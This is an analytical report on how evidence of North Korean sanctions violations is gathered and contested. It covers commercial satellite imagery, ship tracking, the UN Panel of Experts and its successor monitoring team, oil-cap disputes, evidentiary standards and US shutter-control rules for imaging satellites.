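Governments also sent the Panel estimates of how much oil North Korea was importing. The United States submitted images, data and calculations for January to October 2019, and concluded that North Korea had already received many times the yearly limit of 500,000 barrels. Russia and China asked for more conclusive evidence, according to the UN Panel of Experts. A submission covering January to May 2020 led to the same dispute. In the Panel's report (United Nations, 2020), China and Russia object that the estimate is based on assumptions, while the United States calls the evidence robust and sufficient.

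An estimate like this depends on how many trips each tanker made, how much it could hold and how full it was on each trip. The Panel could check the first two fairly well. If a government gave a ship's name, a date and a port, an expert could look for the ship in AIS records and archived satellite images, and find its capacity in a ship register.

Analysts find it much harder to check how full the tanker was. Windward describes an estimate that North Korea received more than 700,000 barrels in 2022 if the tankers were 90 per cent full. The same tankers would have carried about 780,000 barrels if completely full, so the deliveries exceeded the limit if the tankers were more than about 64 per cent full on average. An analyst can roughly judge a tanker's load from how low it sits in the water, but only if a satellite photographs it before it unloads.

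The Russian and Chinese objection therefore has some force against an estimate like the one for 2022, but it is weaker against the American estimate for 2019. If full tankers could have carried five times the limit, they would have exceeded it even if they were only a quarter full. To refute that estimate, a critic would have to show that many of the voyages never happened.

The Panel also could not check what a government had left out. A table of voyages could be correct in every line and still mislead if the government had omitted ships that would embarrass an ally or reveal a secret source. If no commercial satellite had passed over a port on the day listed, the Panel could not confirm or refute that entry.

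### Research groups and the data they buy

In 2019 a large fleet from Chinese waters dredged sand in Haeju Bay, on North Korea's west coast, and carried it away. C4ADS (2020), a non-profit in Washington that investigates smuggling networks, followed the fleet with Planet Labs images and Windward's AIS data. The Panel also used both companies, and its report on 2019 listed sand among North Korea's illicit exports. The two publications may not be separate confirmations of the sand trade, because they could share the same mistake if both relied on the same tracks.

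The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, used Planet Labs and Maxar images to investigate coal smuggling. The Diplomat's *Anatomy of a North Korean Coal Smuggling Operation* (2020) describes a Maxar image of three ships beside floating platforms for moving cargo at sea. A North Korean ship lies alongside a Chinese-flagged ship, which sits high in the water with its holds open, suggesting it was empty and about to load.

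RUSI has also built software that finds and classifies objects in optical and radar images, according to its *Open Source Intelligence and Analysis* page. Such software can save analysts time, but they still need someone to sell them the images.

Some groups share people as well as suppliers. James Byrne investigated North Korean ships at RUSI before founding the Open Source Centre, and is still a senior associate fellow at RUSI. If the two organisations agree about a ship, the same analysts may have produced both findings.

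It is often harder to find out who pays for this work than which images it uses. RUSI's donors have included the British Foreign Office, the European Commission and the arms maker BAE Systems. 38 North belongs to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that has taken money from governments and private foundations. The BBC calls the Open Source Centre a non-profit, but readers cannot learn from that who pays for its images.

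Some private research has a government partner from the start. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for American forces and intelligence services, works with private groups on public studies such as NGA Tearline's *A Snapshot of North Korea's Supply Chain Coal Activity*. The agency says it will also cite these studies internally. A private finding could therefore enter a secret assessment, reach the Panel as the view of a "Member State" and then seem to confirm the study it came from. It is not known whether this ever happened, because the Panel did not name the governments or publish their sources.

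A research group with no formal role could bring a claim to the Panel's attention by publishing it, as one did with a claim about the digging at Yongbyon in 2016. The Panel could then look for an image to test the claim.

### From satellite to Security Council

On 7 May 2025, a year after the Panel ended, Byrne showed the Security Council pictures of foreign-flagged ships loading North Korean coal and iron ore. His centre had traced at least 18 voyages by six ships: the Armani, Cartier, Casio, Sophia, Yi Li 1 and An Yu. Seventeen ended in Chinese ports, and the cargo may have been worth more than $33 million, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Moves to Designate Six Ships in UN Bid*.

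The ships often turned off AIS. At other times they broadcast positions in Russian ports while satellite images showed them loading in North Korea. The United Nations' meeting summary, *Persistent Pursuit of Nuclear Weapons by Pyongyang*, says the team used both high- and medium-resolution images.

Reporting a false position in another country is stronger evidence of deception than sending no signal, which could be due to a broken transmitter. Interference with satellite navigation can shift a ship's reported position, but it is unlikely to do so repeatedly while the ship loads coal.

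The evidence had to pass through several hands before the UN could act on it:

| Step | Who controls it | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph the ship in port | A satellite company | Cloud, no satellite overhead, or a refusal to sell |
| Record its AIS signals | An AIS aggregator | A silent transmitter, or a refusal to sell |
| Match the image to a named ship | The Open Source Centre | An image too coarse to measure the hull |
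| Bring the case to the Council | Governments that ask for a meeting | No government willing to ask |
| Put the ship on the UN blacklist | The 1718 Committee, by consensus | An objection from any of its 15 members |

Byrne did not tell the Council which companies had supplied his images and AIS data, or who funded the centre. He said members could see the evidence on the centre's website. Russia's ambassador noted that the website describes the centre's work as promoting British security, and called Byrne a pseudo-independent expert. China's ambassador rejected the American accusations and said China had always enforced the sanctions strictly, but did not discuss any of the six ships.

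At the same meeting, the United States told the UN Security Council that it would nominate the ships for the blacklist "in the coming days", but it did not do so until December. The *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists seven ships nominated that month, five of them from Byrne's briefing. At the end of May 2026, more than a year after the briefing, the Committee had still not decided on any of the seven.

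Byrne returned to the Council on 30 April 2026 with evidence on five more ships. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Open Briefing* (2026), six Council members, including the United States, Britain and France, had requested the meeting, and two non-members, Japan and South Korea, had joined the request. A research group cannot call such a meeting itself, so it depends on governments that want the Council to hear its evidence.

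The evidence can have an effect even without a UN decision. At the 2025 meeting, the United States urged countries to remove such ships from their flag registries even if the UN had not blacklisted them. Panama, which runs one of the largest registries, said it had used a database shared by several registries to report more than 135 vessels linked to illicit activity.

### Counting coal ships without the Panel

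Satellite images of coal cannot show where it was mined, so an American diplomat quoted by VOA overstated the strength of Byrne's 2026 evidence by calling it "irrefutable".

The origin of coal matters most at Rason, a port in the far north-east of North Korea, because the sanctions allow Russia to export its own coal through it. A Russian-gauge railway connects the port to the border. 38 North's *Coal Exports from Rason at Highest Levels in Years* (2025) uses commercial satellite images to show that coal returned to the pier in April 2024 and that ships loaded it on at least five days that year. The images could not show whether the coal was North Korean or Russian.

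In June 2026 the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, based in Seoul, published a wider study with Data Desk, a British research group. They combined satellite images and ship tracking with 22 interviews with former prisoners, former officials and other North Koreans who had left the country. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) gives these figures:

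| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large ships seen at five North Korean ports | 783 | 3,756 |
| Ships seen at Nampo, one of the five | 554 | More than 3,000 |
| Foreign port visits by sanctioned ships | 4 | 25 |

The port count includes ships with any cargo, not only coal. It also appears to count sightings, so a ship that waits at Nampo for a week could appear several times. If satellites photographed the ports more often in 2025 than in 2019, the count would rise even if traffic did not. The fivefold increase is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but it does not show that voyages rose fivefold.

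The figure for foreign port visits comes from ship tracking, so it misses ships that kept their transmitters off. Crews who felt safer after the Panel ended might also have left their transmitters on more often, which would raise the figure even if the number of visits stayed the same.

The study links the growth in trade to the end of the Panel in 2024. But the pandemic and North Korea's new alliance with Russia also changed the country's trade between 2019 and 2025, the two years compared. Yearly counts from just before and just after the Panel ended would be a better test, though they still could not separate the effect of the Panel's absence from that of the alliance.

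All Eyes on Wagner's *Sailing Sanctions* (2026), a partner group's summary of the study, says the study identifies 47 high-risk vessels, some already under sanctions and others that behaved similarly. Lloyd's List's *North Korea’s sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark* also reports 91 suspected ship-to-ship transfers in 2025, the most in 11 years. It gives the same rise in port visits, from four to 25, so it is almost certainly reporting the same study rather than confirming it independently.

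South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, some of it probably with forged papers that gave its origin as Russian. A member of parliament made the estimate public, and the Citizens' Alliance called the figure a "bare minimum". A large bulk carrier holds about 39,000 tons, so 1.5 million tons would be only about 38 full loads, but many North Korean ships are much smaller and would need more trips.

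*Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that at least 13 North Korean ships, several under sanctions, broadcast positions near a coal terminal in the Russian Far East within about a month. They may have gone there to pass off their coal as Russian. But the ships in Byrne's 2025 briefing had broadcast false positions in Russian ports while they loaded in North Korea, so AIS signals alone cannot prove that the 13 ships were near the terminal. A satellite image taken at the time of the broadcasts could show whether they were there.

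Sokolin's employer, NK News, buys satellite images from Planet Labs, one of the Panel's former suppliers. *Cargo vessel becomes stranded off North Korea's coast, possibly to be scrapped* (Sokolin, 2026) uses Planet Labs images to show that a ship about 100 metres long appeared outside Chongjin, on the east coast, between 16 and 19 October.

### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

The Panel's closest successor is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven governments set up in October 2024. Its members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The team has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia takes part.

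The team has published three reports. The first, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Korean IT workers. The members presented the second report at an open briefing at UN headquarters in January 2026, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The third, in September 2026, covered North Koreans working abroad.

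Most of the first report's evidence came from the members. Of the 14 figures in MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), 11 are credited to "An MSMT participating state". Two come from Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, and one from the Open Source Centre. The text also refers to "commercial vessel tracking data" without naming the company.

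The Panel credited Maxar, Planet Labs and Windward by name, so a sceptic knew where to buy the same data. A reader of the MSMT report cannot tell whether a government took a picture with its own satellite or bought it. But many captions give a place and date, as with the picture of the Russian ship Angara at the North Korean port of Rajin on 25 October 2024. A sceptic could search the commercial archives for another image of the same place on that day, but might not find one.

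The images from Conflict Armament Research do not depend on satellites, because its investigators examined the wreckage of missiles in Ukraine. They identified the first missile as North Korean from its steering parts, the pattern of bolts around its igniter and Korean letters on its components. Parts of a later missile carried the number 113, which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. Three members of the UN Panel also travelled to Ukraine in April 2024 and concluded, according to press reports, that a missile that hit Kharkiv was North Korean. A satellite company could not have prevented either investigation, though Ukraine could have by refusing access to the wreckage.

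The report gives two very different estimates of ammunition shipments. One member government said Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025, a period almost twice as long. Part of the gap may exist because the centre counted only certain common types of shell and rocket. Others can examine the centre's assumptions, since it worked from hundreds of satellite images and three-dimensional models of ships, containers and munitions, but the government's method is secret.

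For oil, the eleven governments relied on outside research. Their report cites an analysis by the Open Source Centre and the BBC, which found that North Korean tankers had visited a Russian oil terminal 43 times between March and October 2024 and collected more than a million barrels. BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* (2024) attributes the finding to the centre's analysis of satellite images. The BBC story, the centre's research and the governments' report therefore all depend on the same images, though a reader who found the figure in all three might think three investigators had reached it separately.

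The 2026 report is about a subject that satellites are badly suited to. An image can show a factory but not the nationality of the people inside. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) instead draws on government information and open sources, and says the team could not independently verify everything it took from the media. Its estimates are correspondingly wide:

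| Where | North Korean workers |
|---|---|
| China | 20,000 to 70,000 |
| Russia | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| All countries | 35,600 to 101,280 |

About three-quarters of the uncertainty in the total comes from China. The team expresses "high confidence" in its findings, but that confidence is easier to accept for the labour programme's existence than for its size.

Before publication, the MSMT told 35 countries what it had found about workers on their territory and gave them a chance to respond. It included replies that offered new information or described action the countries had taken. This lets the accused governments try to correct mistakes, but the MSMT's members decide which replies to print.

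### Can a monitor outside the UN be credible?

Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the Panel's former finance expert, argues that a monitoring body outside the UN lacks credibility. Russia made a related legal argument in 2025, telling the Security Council that the MSMT had bypassed the Council, contradicted the UN Charter and had no legitimate mandate.

The MSMT's defenders answer that the sanctions still bind every country and that somebody has to report on them. South Korea told the Council that the eleven states had joined to help all UN members meet their obligations. Denmark said it would much rather have the Panel back, but until then it had to rely on other sources, including the MSMT and the Open Source Centre.

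Working outside the UN also has an advantage, because Russia and China cannot keep violations by their own companies out of the MSMT's reports. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* explains that they could do this at the UN through their experts on the Panel and their vetoes in the Committee.

But the Chinese and Russian experts also tested the evidence, and their governments found it harder to dismiss findings that these experts had accepted. In the MSMT, the same group of allied governments collects much of the evidence, interprets it and decides what to publish. 38 North also warns that members may hold back for their own reasons. Many trade heavily with China, and the United States might spare Russian companies to protect talks on Ukraine.

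Credibility also depends on the audience. 38 North expected neutral governments to ignore the MSMT, because enforcement costs money and cooperation would look like siding with the West. It thought multinational companies would take it more seriously, since they could lose access to Western banks. It also expected Russia and China to block action at the UN, and MSMT members to use the team's findings for national sanctions.

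Events since then partly support that forecast. North Korea dismissed the team as a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). In October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement highlighting the MSMT's findings and welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*). Those sanctions apply only under the laws of the governments that imposed them. A UN listing would also bind China and Russia, but they can block it in the Committee.

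## Whether Western sourcing makes the evidence partial

Russia objects mainly to who produces the evidence. In May 2025 its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the UN Security Council that the Panel had "discredited itself completely" because its experts collected biased information from Western media. He said of the MSMT that "those who pay the piper call the tune" and that its reports would undoubtedly be disinformation, but he did not identify any forged image or wrongly named ship.

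China's ambassador instead argued that the Council should not focus unduly on sanctions and pressure, and that sanctions should serve a political settlement. He also told the United States to get its facts straight, and said China had shouldered more than 90 per cent of the international obligations and the costs that came with them.

Russia went further at the Council's meeting on 30 April 2026, when Nebenzia called for an easing of the sanctions and said North Korea's violations were "unrelated to maintaining international peace and security", according to Financial News (2026). If that is Russia's view, better evidence of violations would not change its vote.

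The Panel's defenders answer that Russia was hiding its own arms trade with North Korea. The United States told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the Panel had supplied "crucial, objective information". South Korea said the Panel had served the Council faithfully for 15 years, and that Russia had backed the resolutions it was now breaking. Slovenia asked whether it was "a mere coincidence" that Russia cast its veto just as the Panel began to investigate Russian breaches of the arms embargo. In the UN General Assembly debate on the veto, Brazil called the Panel imperfect, as most panels can be, but crucial for gathering information.

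Russia probably objected to open-ended sanctions at least as much as to the Panel's sources. Nebenzia said that in April 2024, after the veto, Russia proposed a resolution to extend the Panel's mandate and regularly review the sanctions, and that the United States and its allies rejected it. If Russia had thought the Panel's work worthless, it would have had little reason to propose extending it, except as a bargaining chip.

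But a critic with a bad motive can still be right. Put as an argument, the Russian objection runs:

1. The companies that supply the evidence hold licences from, or sell to, governments that are parties to the dispute.
2. Those governments and companies influence what evidence is collected and released.
3. Outsiders cannot see what they left out.
4. Therefore the findings are unreliable.

The three premises are mostly true. The conclusion follows for some kinds of finding and not for others.

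### How far the premises hold

The suppliers have ties to governments in the dispute. Planet Labs, Maxar and S&P Global, which are among the main suppliers, are all American, so the United States has legal authority over them. According to Security Council Report, the United States is also the Council's "penholder" on North Korea, meaning it drafts the Council's texts on the subject. It also brings many of the accusations.

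Western governments and companies also influence what evidence exists. A satellite company usually takes its sharpest pictures where a customer has ordered them, so its archive is fullest for places its customers already worry about. Governments choose which of their images to hand over, and nobody can make them release the rest.

Russia and China had influence too. Foreign tracking companies lost most of their data from China's coast after new Chinese laws took effect in 2021. Both countries could also help decide who served on the Panel. Kapoor explains that UN officials send the proposed names for each expert panel to the relevant sanctions committee, where any Council member can object without giving a reason. Russia could therefore have blocked any of the experts it later accused of bias.

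Several governments put pressure on the experts. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the Panel's former finance expert, told Wit that by 2019 the United States had tried to place on the Panel someone who had represented it in the 1718 Committee. China's expert was then replaced by an official who reported directly to the foreign ministry, and other countries followed. She said the reports grew shorter and more diluted as governments pushed harder, though the experts kept some of the material in annexes. The omissions may therefore have protected China or Russia as easily as the United States.

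Kleine-Ahlbrandt said she aimed to leave all governments "equally unhappy", and her report on SWIFT, the Belgian payment-messaging company, dismayed Western ones. In 2019 she wrote about the trouble aid groups had getting sanctions exemptions. By her account, almost every government except the United States praised that section, and the Committee then handled requests faster. She said the United States had led the delays in handling them, in retaliation for Russian and Chinese delays in adding names to the blacklist.

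These cases are good evidence that at least one expert was willing to embarrass her own government. They are weaker evidence about satellite images and ship tracks, because neither case depended on them. A bank's use of a payment network leaves records in Belgium, and aid groups can describe their own delays, so no American company could have biased either finding by choosing what to photograph.

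Whether outsiders can detect missing evidence depends on who left it out. A critic can search a company's archive to find out whether it photographed a port on a given day. Governments publish no such catalogue of their secret images. But the accused states often hold records that the Panel never saw. China, for example, could publish the cargo papers for the Hung Bong 3, the North Korean ship it said had entered Lianyungang empty. A small country whose flag a smuggler has used may have no comparable records to publish.

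### Fabrication, misreading and selection

"Unreliable" can mean three things. Fabrication is inventing or altering evidence. Misreading is drawing the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence, such as mistaking one tanker for another of the same length. Selection is choosing genuine evidence that gives a false picture of the whole.

A company that forged a dated image of a port would run a serious risk, because a rival's satellite might have photographed the same port that day. A government that supplied a forgery anonymously would run less risk, because readers would not know whom to blame. Images are more likely to be misread than forged, and a sceptic can expose a misreading if the Panel publishes the image and explains its reasoning. Selective evidence is the hardest problem to detect, because every finding may prove correct when checked.

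In an invented example, countries A and B each host 100 illegal transfers between ships in a year. Satellites watch A's waters 50% of the time and B's 5% of the time, so monitors find about 50 transfers in A and 5 in B. All 55 findings are true, but a reader who compares the totals will think the problem is ten times worse in A, when it is equally bad in both.

If the monitors publish what share of the time they watched, anyone can correct the comparison. For A, 50 transfers divided by one half gives an estimate of 100, and for B, five divided by one twentieth also gives 100. The estimate for B is much rougher because the monitors could easily have seen anywhere from one to nine transfers by chance, which would put the estimate between 20 and 180. The same kind of chance variation would put the estimate for A between about 80 and 120.

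The correction also assumes that the monitors watched at random times. If they looked at B only after a tip, they would catch more than a twentieth of its transfers, and the corrected figure would be too high. Crews can also make the correction unreliable by moving from A to B once they learn where the satellites are pointed.

Raw totals also don't account for how much each country trades with North Korea, which bears on China's remark about its 90 per cent share of the obligations. If China handles nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, it would host about nine-tenths of the violations even with officials as strict as everyone else's. A long list of Chinese cases would show that violations happen in China, but not that China enforces the rules less well than other countries.

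Uneven watching therefore damages some claims and leaves others almost untouched:

| Claim | Effect of uneven watching |
|---|---|
| This ship loaded coal at this port on this day | None, if the image and the identification are sound |
| At least 50 transfers took place | None, because missed transfers only raise the number |
| North Korea imported more oil than the limit allows | None, if the deliveries already counted exceed the limit |
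| Country A hosts more transfers than country B | Can reverse the answer |
| Violations doubled in a year | Can create or hide the rise |

The one exception to the claim about a single ship is that a supplier might hold back an image that would clear it. For instance, a government might give the Panel a picture of a North Korean freighter entering a Chinese port but withhold one from the day before that showed its holds empty. The published picture would be genuine but misleading. Nothing in the public record shows that a government did this to the Panel, but an outsider would have great difficulty discovering it.

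Most of what the Panel needed to prove could be proved even if monitoring was uneven. A state can inspect a ship without knowing whether that ship is typical. Comparisons matter more in the political argument over which country is mainly to blame, and the Russian objection is much stronger there.

### The letter from 55 governments

A dispute over oil in the Panel's last months illustrates these distinctions. In November 2023, 55 governments wrote to the UN that they assessed North Korean tankers had delivered refined oil to the country at least 87 times between 1 January and 15 September that year. The smuggled total was up to 1.5 million barrels, three times the yearly limit, according to NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024).

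China and Russia, both members of the 1718 Committee, disputed the assessment and called the evidence insufficient. The Panel reported the disagreement in March 2024 but did not settle it. The Panel said it could not separate licit deliveries from illicit ones.

Selective evidence is a poor objection to this letter because the 55 governments were claiming that total oil deliveries to North Korea had passed a fixed limit. Any deliveries they missed, or deliberately left out to avoid embarrassing a friendly country, would make the total higher. Deliberate omissions would be unfair to the countries the letter did point to, but North Korea would still have received at least as much oil as the letter described.

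A better objection is that the evidence may have been misread. A tanker may have arrived empty, carried something else or been counted twice under two names, and correcting any of these mistakes would lower the total. But there would have to be many of them to bring the total below the year's limit. The 87 deliveries needed to average only about 5,750 barrels to reach that limit, and a small coastal tanker can hold more than three times as much.

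The Panel's caveat raises a separate problem, double counting. North Korea may legally import some refined oil, and the governments that supply it are supposed to report the amounts to the Committee. An image of a tanker at a North Korean terminal does not show whether a government reported its cargo. If the official figures already included some of the 87 deliveries, adding the two sets of numbers would count that oil twice.

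The caveat matters a great deal for a charge against one tanker or supplier, but less for the charge that North Korea exceeded its limit, because licit and illicit deliveries both count towards the total. The Panel could therefore have found a breach without determining which deliveries were illegal, provided it was confident that the total exceeded 500,000 barrels.

The 55 signatures do not provide that confidence by themselves, because a government can sign out of trust in the country that prepared the assessment, without having a satellite or any images of its own. If all 55 governments relied on the same set of images, the assessment would have wide political support but rest on a single observation.

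China and Russia, which objected to the finding, were not neutral either. Tankers bound for North Korea have used waters near China, and research from 2024 traced others to a Russian terminal. Both governments therefore had a reason to resist the finding, but they also had records that might have refuted part of it. Russia, for example, could show what its terminals had loaded. Export records would not settle the matter completely, because they might not show a foreign tanker that passed oil to a North Korean one at sea.

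It was therefore fair to call the evidence "insufficient" to show which deliveries were illegal, but this was a weaker answer to the claim about the total.

These doubts were easily lost when the claim was repeated. The NK News headline presents the breach as a fact, although the line beneath it attributes the claim to 55 countries and says that China and Russia dispute it. In a 2025 report published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the MSMT wrote that the oil supplied to North Korea in 2024 far exceeded the limit. The governments may have had better evidence for that year, but no Chinese or Russian experts took part who could have asked for a caveat.

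### What counts as enough evidence

The objectors had no binding standard to which they could hold the letter or the Panel. UN sanctions panels largely set their own rules of evidence. The nearest thing to a common code is a 2006 report by the Council's Informal Working Group on General Issues of Sanctions, known by its document number, S/2006/997. As Kapoor summarises it, the group recommended that panels:

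- identify their sources as far as possible;
- corroborate their findings through credible sources;
- give those they name as violators a right of reply;
- explain their methods in their reports.

In *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, the UN Security Council took note of the group's methods "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to do the same, but it did not turn them into law. Kapoor found that panels have largely followed the advice to explain their methods.

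The panels' standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. One author Kapoor cites puts it close to a "preponderance of evidence", meaning a claim is more likely true than not. The UN's lawyers reportedly advise panels to support each allegation with two independent, verifiable sources, but it is unclear how consistently the panels do this.

A lower standard makes sense when the result is an inspection or a further inquiry. A UN panel's report led the Dutch authorities to investigate Guus Kouwenhoven, an arms dealer and timber trader, and a court later found him guilty of breaking a UN arms embargo. The report did not need to prove the case, because the court had to test the evidence itself. But if a company loses its bank or insurer after a panel names it, a court may never test the evidence against it.

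Experts disagree about whether stricter common rules would help. The *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, which five governments sponsored in 2015, records that some experts wanted clear, public methods because they thought governments would then feel safer dealing with the panels and share more information. Others feared that standard rules would reduce the experts' flexibility and independence, since each panel has a different job.

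The Panel's usual kinds of evidence meet the existing standards to very different degrees:

| Evidence | Do readers know the source? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dated Maxar image | Yes | Yes, by buying it or a rival's image |
| Windward's judgement that two identities belong to one ship | Yes | They can check the positions but not the software's reasoning |
| An image from an unnamed government | No | Only if another satellite photographed the place at about the same time |
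| An unnamed government's table of voyages | No | Entry by entry, where tracks or images exist, but not for what it omits |

Proprietary evidence can satisfy the lawyers' advice if the Panel pairs it with a different kind of evidence. An AIS track comes from a radio signal and a satellite image from a camera or radar, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both. The fact that both sellers are Western makes little difference to that risk, though it may influence which ships they watch. Windward's matching of identities is harder to corroborate with a second kind of evidence.

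Evidence from an unnamed source can satisfy the 2006 recommendations, because the phrase "as far as possible" allows for sources that must stay secret. It cannot satisfy the two-source advice on its own, and adding a commercial image may not be enough, because the government that supplied the evidence may have bought the same image. The experts could ask the government where its picture came from, but it does not have to tell them, and readers have no way to ask.

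Secrecy also weakens the right of reply. Kleine-Ahlbrandt told Wit that the Panel always gave an organisation ample opportunity to comply before naming it publicly. A shipowner who learns only that a "Member State" has reported a transfer can do little more than deny it, whereas one who receives a dated photograph can argue that the vessel is someone else's or produce a log showing the ship was elsewhere.

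The MSMT faces the same difficulty, and more of its evidence comes from unnamed governments. Security Council Report notes that some Council members appear to feel the team lacks the authority of a Council-mandated body, and suggests that the team could admit more members and explain its work more fully. An account of its methods would help readers spot misinterpreted evidence. New members with no stake in the result could also help reveal selective publication if they can see the evidence the others decided not to publish.

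## Shutter control: the legal power to stop commercial imaging

Planet Labs and Maxar, two of the Panel's main suppliers of satellite images, need a US government licence to operate their satellites. Some licences let the government order a company to stop photographing a place or to stop releasing images of it. The industry calls this power shutter control, and the order is called a limited-operations directive. Since 2020 the power has covered only satellites whose images have no foreign substitute on the market. No limited-operations directive is publicly known. The government has instead bought up images, signed contracts that give it priority, or asked companies to withhold images.

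### Who needs a licence

The licensing law dates from 1992, when there were no private imaging satellites. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* bars anyone under American jurisdiction from operating one without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. The ban also covers operating through a subsidiary, so an American company cannot avoid it by registering its satellites to a subsidiary abroad.

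A small office in the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, handles the licences. It can also investigate companies and seize records, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024).

*Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the detailed rules. They apply to American citizens, permanent residents and companies anywhere in the world, and to foreigners who operate a satellite from the United States. The operator is whoever has the final say over what the satellite photographs. A customer who orders an image does not need a licence, so the Panel did not need one.

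The rules cover orbiting instruments whose data can be turned into images of the Earth's surface. A satellite that only receives AIS signals produces no such images, so it appears to fall outside the licensing system. A directive could therefore cut off images of a tanker but probably not the record of its AIS broadcasts.

One licence condition could help the governments that the Panel accused. If a government asks for images of its own territory, the company must offer the images it has on reasonable terms, unless the law or the licence forbids it. China, which disputed the Panel's account of the Hung Bong 3 at Lianyungang, could request images of that port from American companies. North Korea formally has the same right, but American sanctions would probably block the sale.

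### How foreign competition decides the tier

The 2020 rule sorts satellite systems into three tiers according to who else sells similar data:

| Tier | Who else sells substantially the same data | Must the company obey limited-operations directives? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside the US licensing system, such as a foreign company | No |
| 2 | Only other companies with US licences | Yes |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes, and the government can add temporary conditions |

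NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the notice that introduced the rule, explains that if a foreign satellite can collect the same data, an order to American companies will not keep the data secret and the companies will only lose business. An order can work if every seller has a US licence.

"Substantially the same" means that a buyer could use one product in place of the other. Besides resolution, officials consider how often the satellites return, what time of day they pass, which colours they record and what restrictions foreign governments impose. Suppose an American fleet can photograph a port ten times a day at 0.5 m resolution, and the best foreign seller offers equally sharp images every other day. The foreign images would do for mapping the port, but they would be a poor substitute for someone trying to catch two tankers that meet for three hours,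 so the American fleet might belong in Tier 2 or 3.

Private buyers must also be able to obtain the data readily and consistently. A Chinese spy satellite with excellent cameras does not move an American company into Tier 1, because its images are not for sale.

A system can move to a less restricted tier when foreign competitors catch up, but it moves to a more restricted tier only if the company asks to change its licence, for instance to fly a better camera. If a foreign competitor later went bankrupt, officials would have no evident way under the Code of Federal Regulations to move the American company back under shutter control.

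The regulations do not list companies by tier, so it is unclear from them whether a directive could restrict Planet's daily coverage or Maxar's sharpest pictures. But the government can shut off only images that have no foreign substitute, and a monitor that relies on American satellites would find those the hardest to replace.

### What a directive can order, and who decides

A directive can temporarily limit what a company collects, what it distributes, or both. A 2017 memorandum between the departments involved, reproduced as an appendix in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists options milder than a complete ban: delaying images, lowering their quality, narrowing the satellite's field of view, obscuring part of the picture or encrypting the data. The restriction should cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary, but the memorandum sets no maximum for either.

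Companies in Tiers 2 and 3 must be ready to comply at all times. They need strong encryption on their satellite links and a contact whom officials can reach. The government must give at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection, but during a directive it can demand immediate access to any part of the system.

The Secretary of Defense can call for a directive during a period of increased concern for national security, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary of State can call for one to meet international obligations or foreign policy interests. These grounds are much broader than protecting troops in a war. As worded, the rule could allow the State Department to restrict images of North Korean ports because publishing them might upset negotiations with Pyongyang.

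Neither secretary can delegate the decision. They should normally consult the Commerce Department first, but can skip this if the matter is urgent. Commerce must then notify the companies immediately, even if its own secretary disagrees. The Secretary of Commerce can take the disagreement to the president's national security adviser, who can refer it to the president. The departments aim to settle it within seven working days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

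Disputes over whether to grant a licence move more slowly and can pass through three committees of increasingly senior officials before reaching cabinet secretaries and the president. Commerce withholds the licence during the dispute, so in both procedures the cautious side prevails until someone overrules it.

The companies have little recourse within the system. They can appeal against a refused licence or the choice of tier, but not on matters that involve military or foreign affairs. The memorandum also gives them no enforceable rights. A company that objected to a directive would probably have to challenge it in court on constitutional grounds.

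### How the rules loosened

An older, stricter rule governed American satellites for the Panel's first eleven years. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2006) shows how much discretion the government kept. One commenter wanted the rule to define "adversary" so companies would know when the government might interrupt their business. NOAA refused because national security strategy documents dealt with that question.

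NOAA also claimed authority over foreign companies with substantial American connections. Launching on an American rocket or marketing images from a US office could count towards such a connection.

At the time, companies had to hold any image sharper than 0.82 m for 24 hours before releasing it to a customer not approved by the US government. They also faced limits on selling such customers images sharper than 0.5 m. A day's delay would hardly affect a panel that reports on a nuclear site twice a year, but it would greatly hinder a navy trying to intercept a tanker. NOAA reviewed these limits periodically, so they may have been looser by the time of the Panel's later reports.

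By 2020 foreign competition had weakened the case for these controls. NOAA counted 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006. In 2020 there were 73 active American licences, and more than 250 additional foreign systems were in service or planned. American radar companies could not sell images sharper than 0.5 m, while some foreign rivals sold images at 0.24 m. The Aerospace Corporation (2018), a non-profit that advises the US government on space, had argued that shutter control would fail if it bound only American systems.

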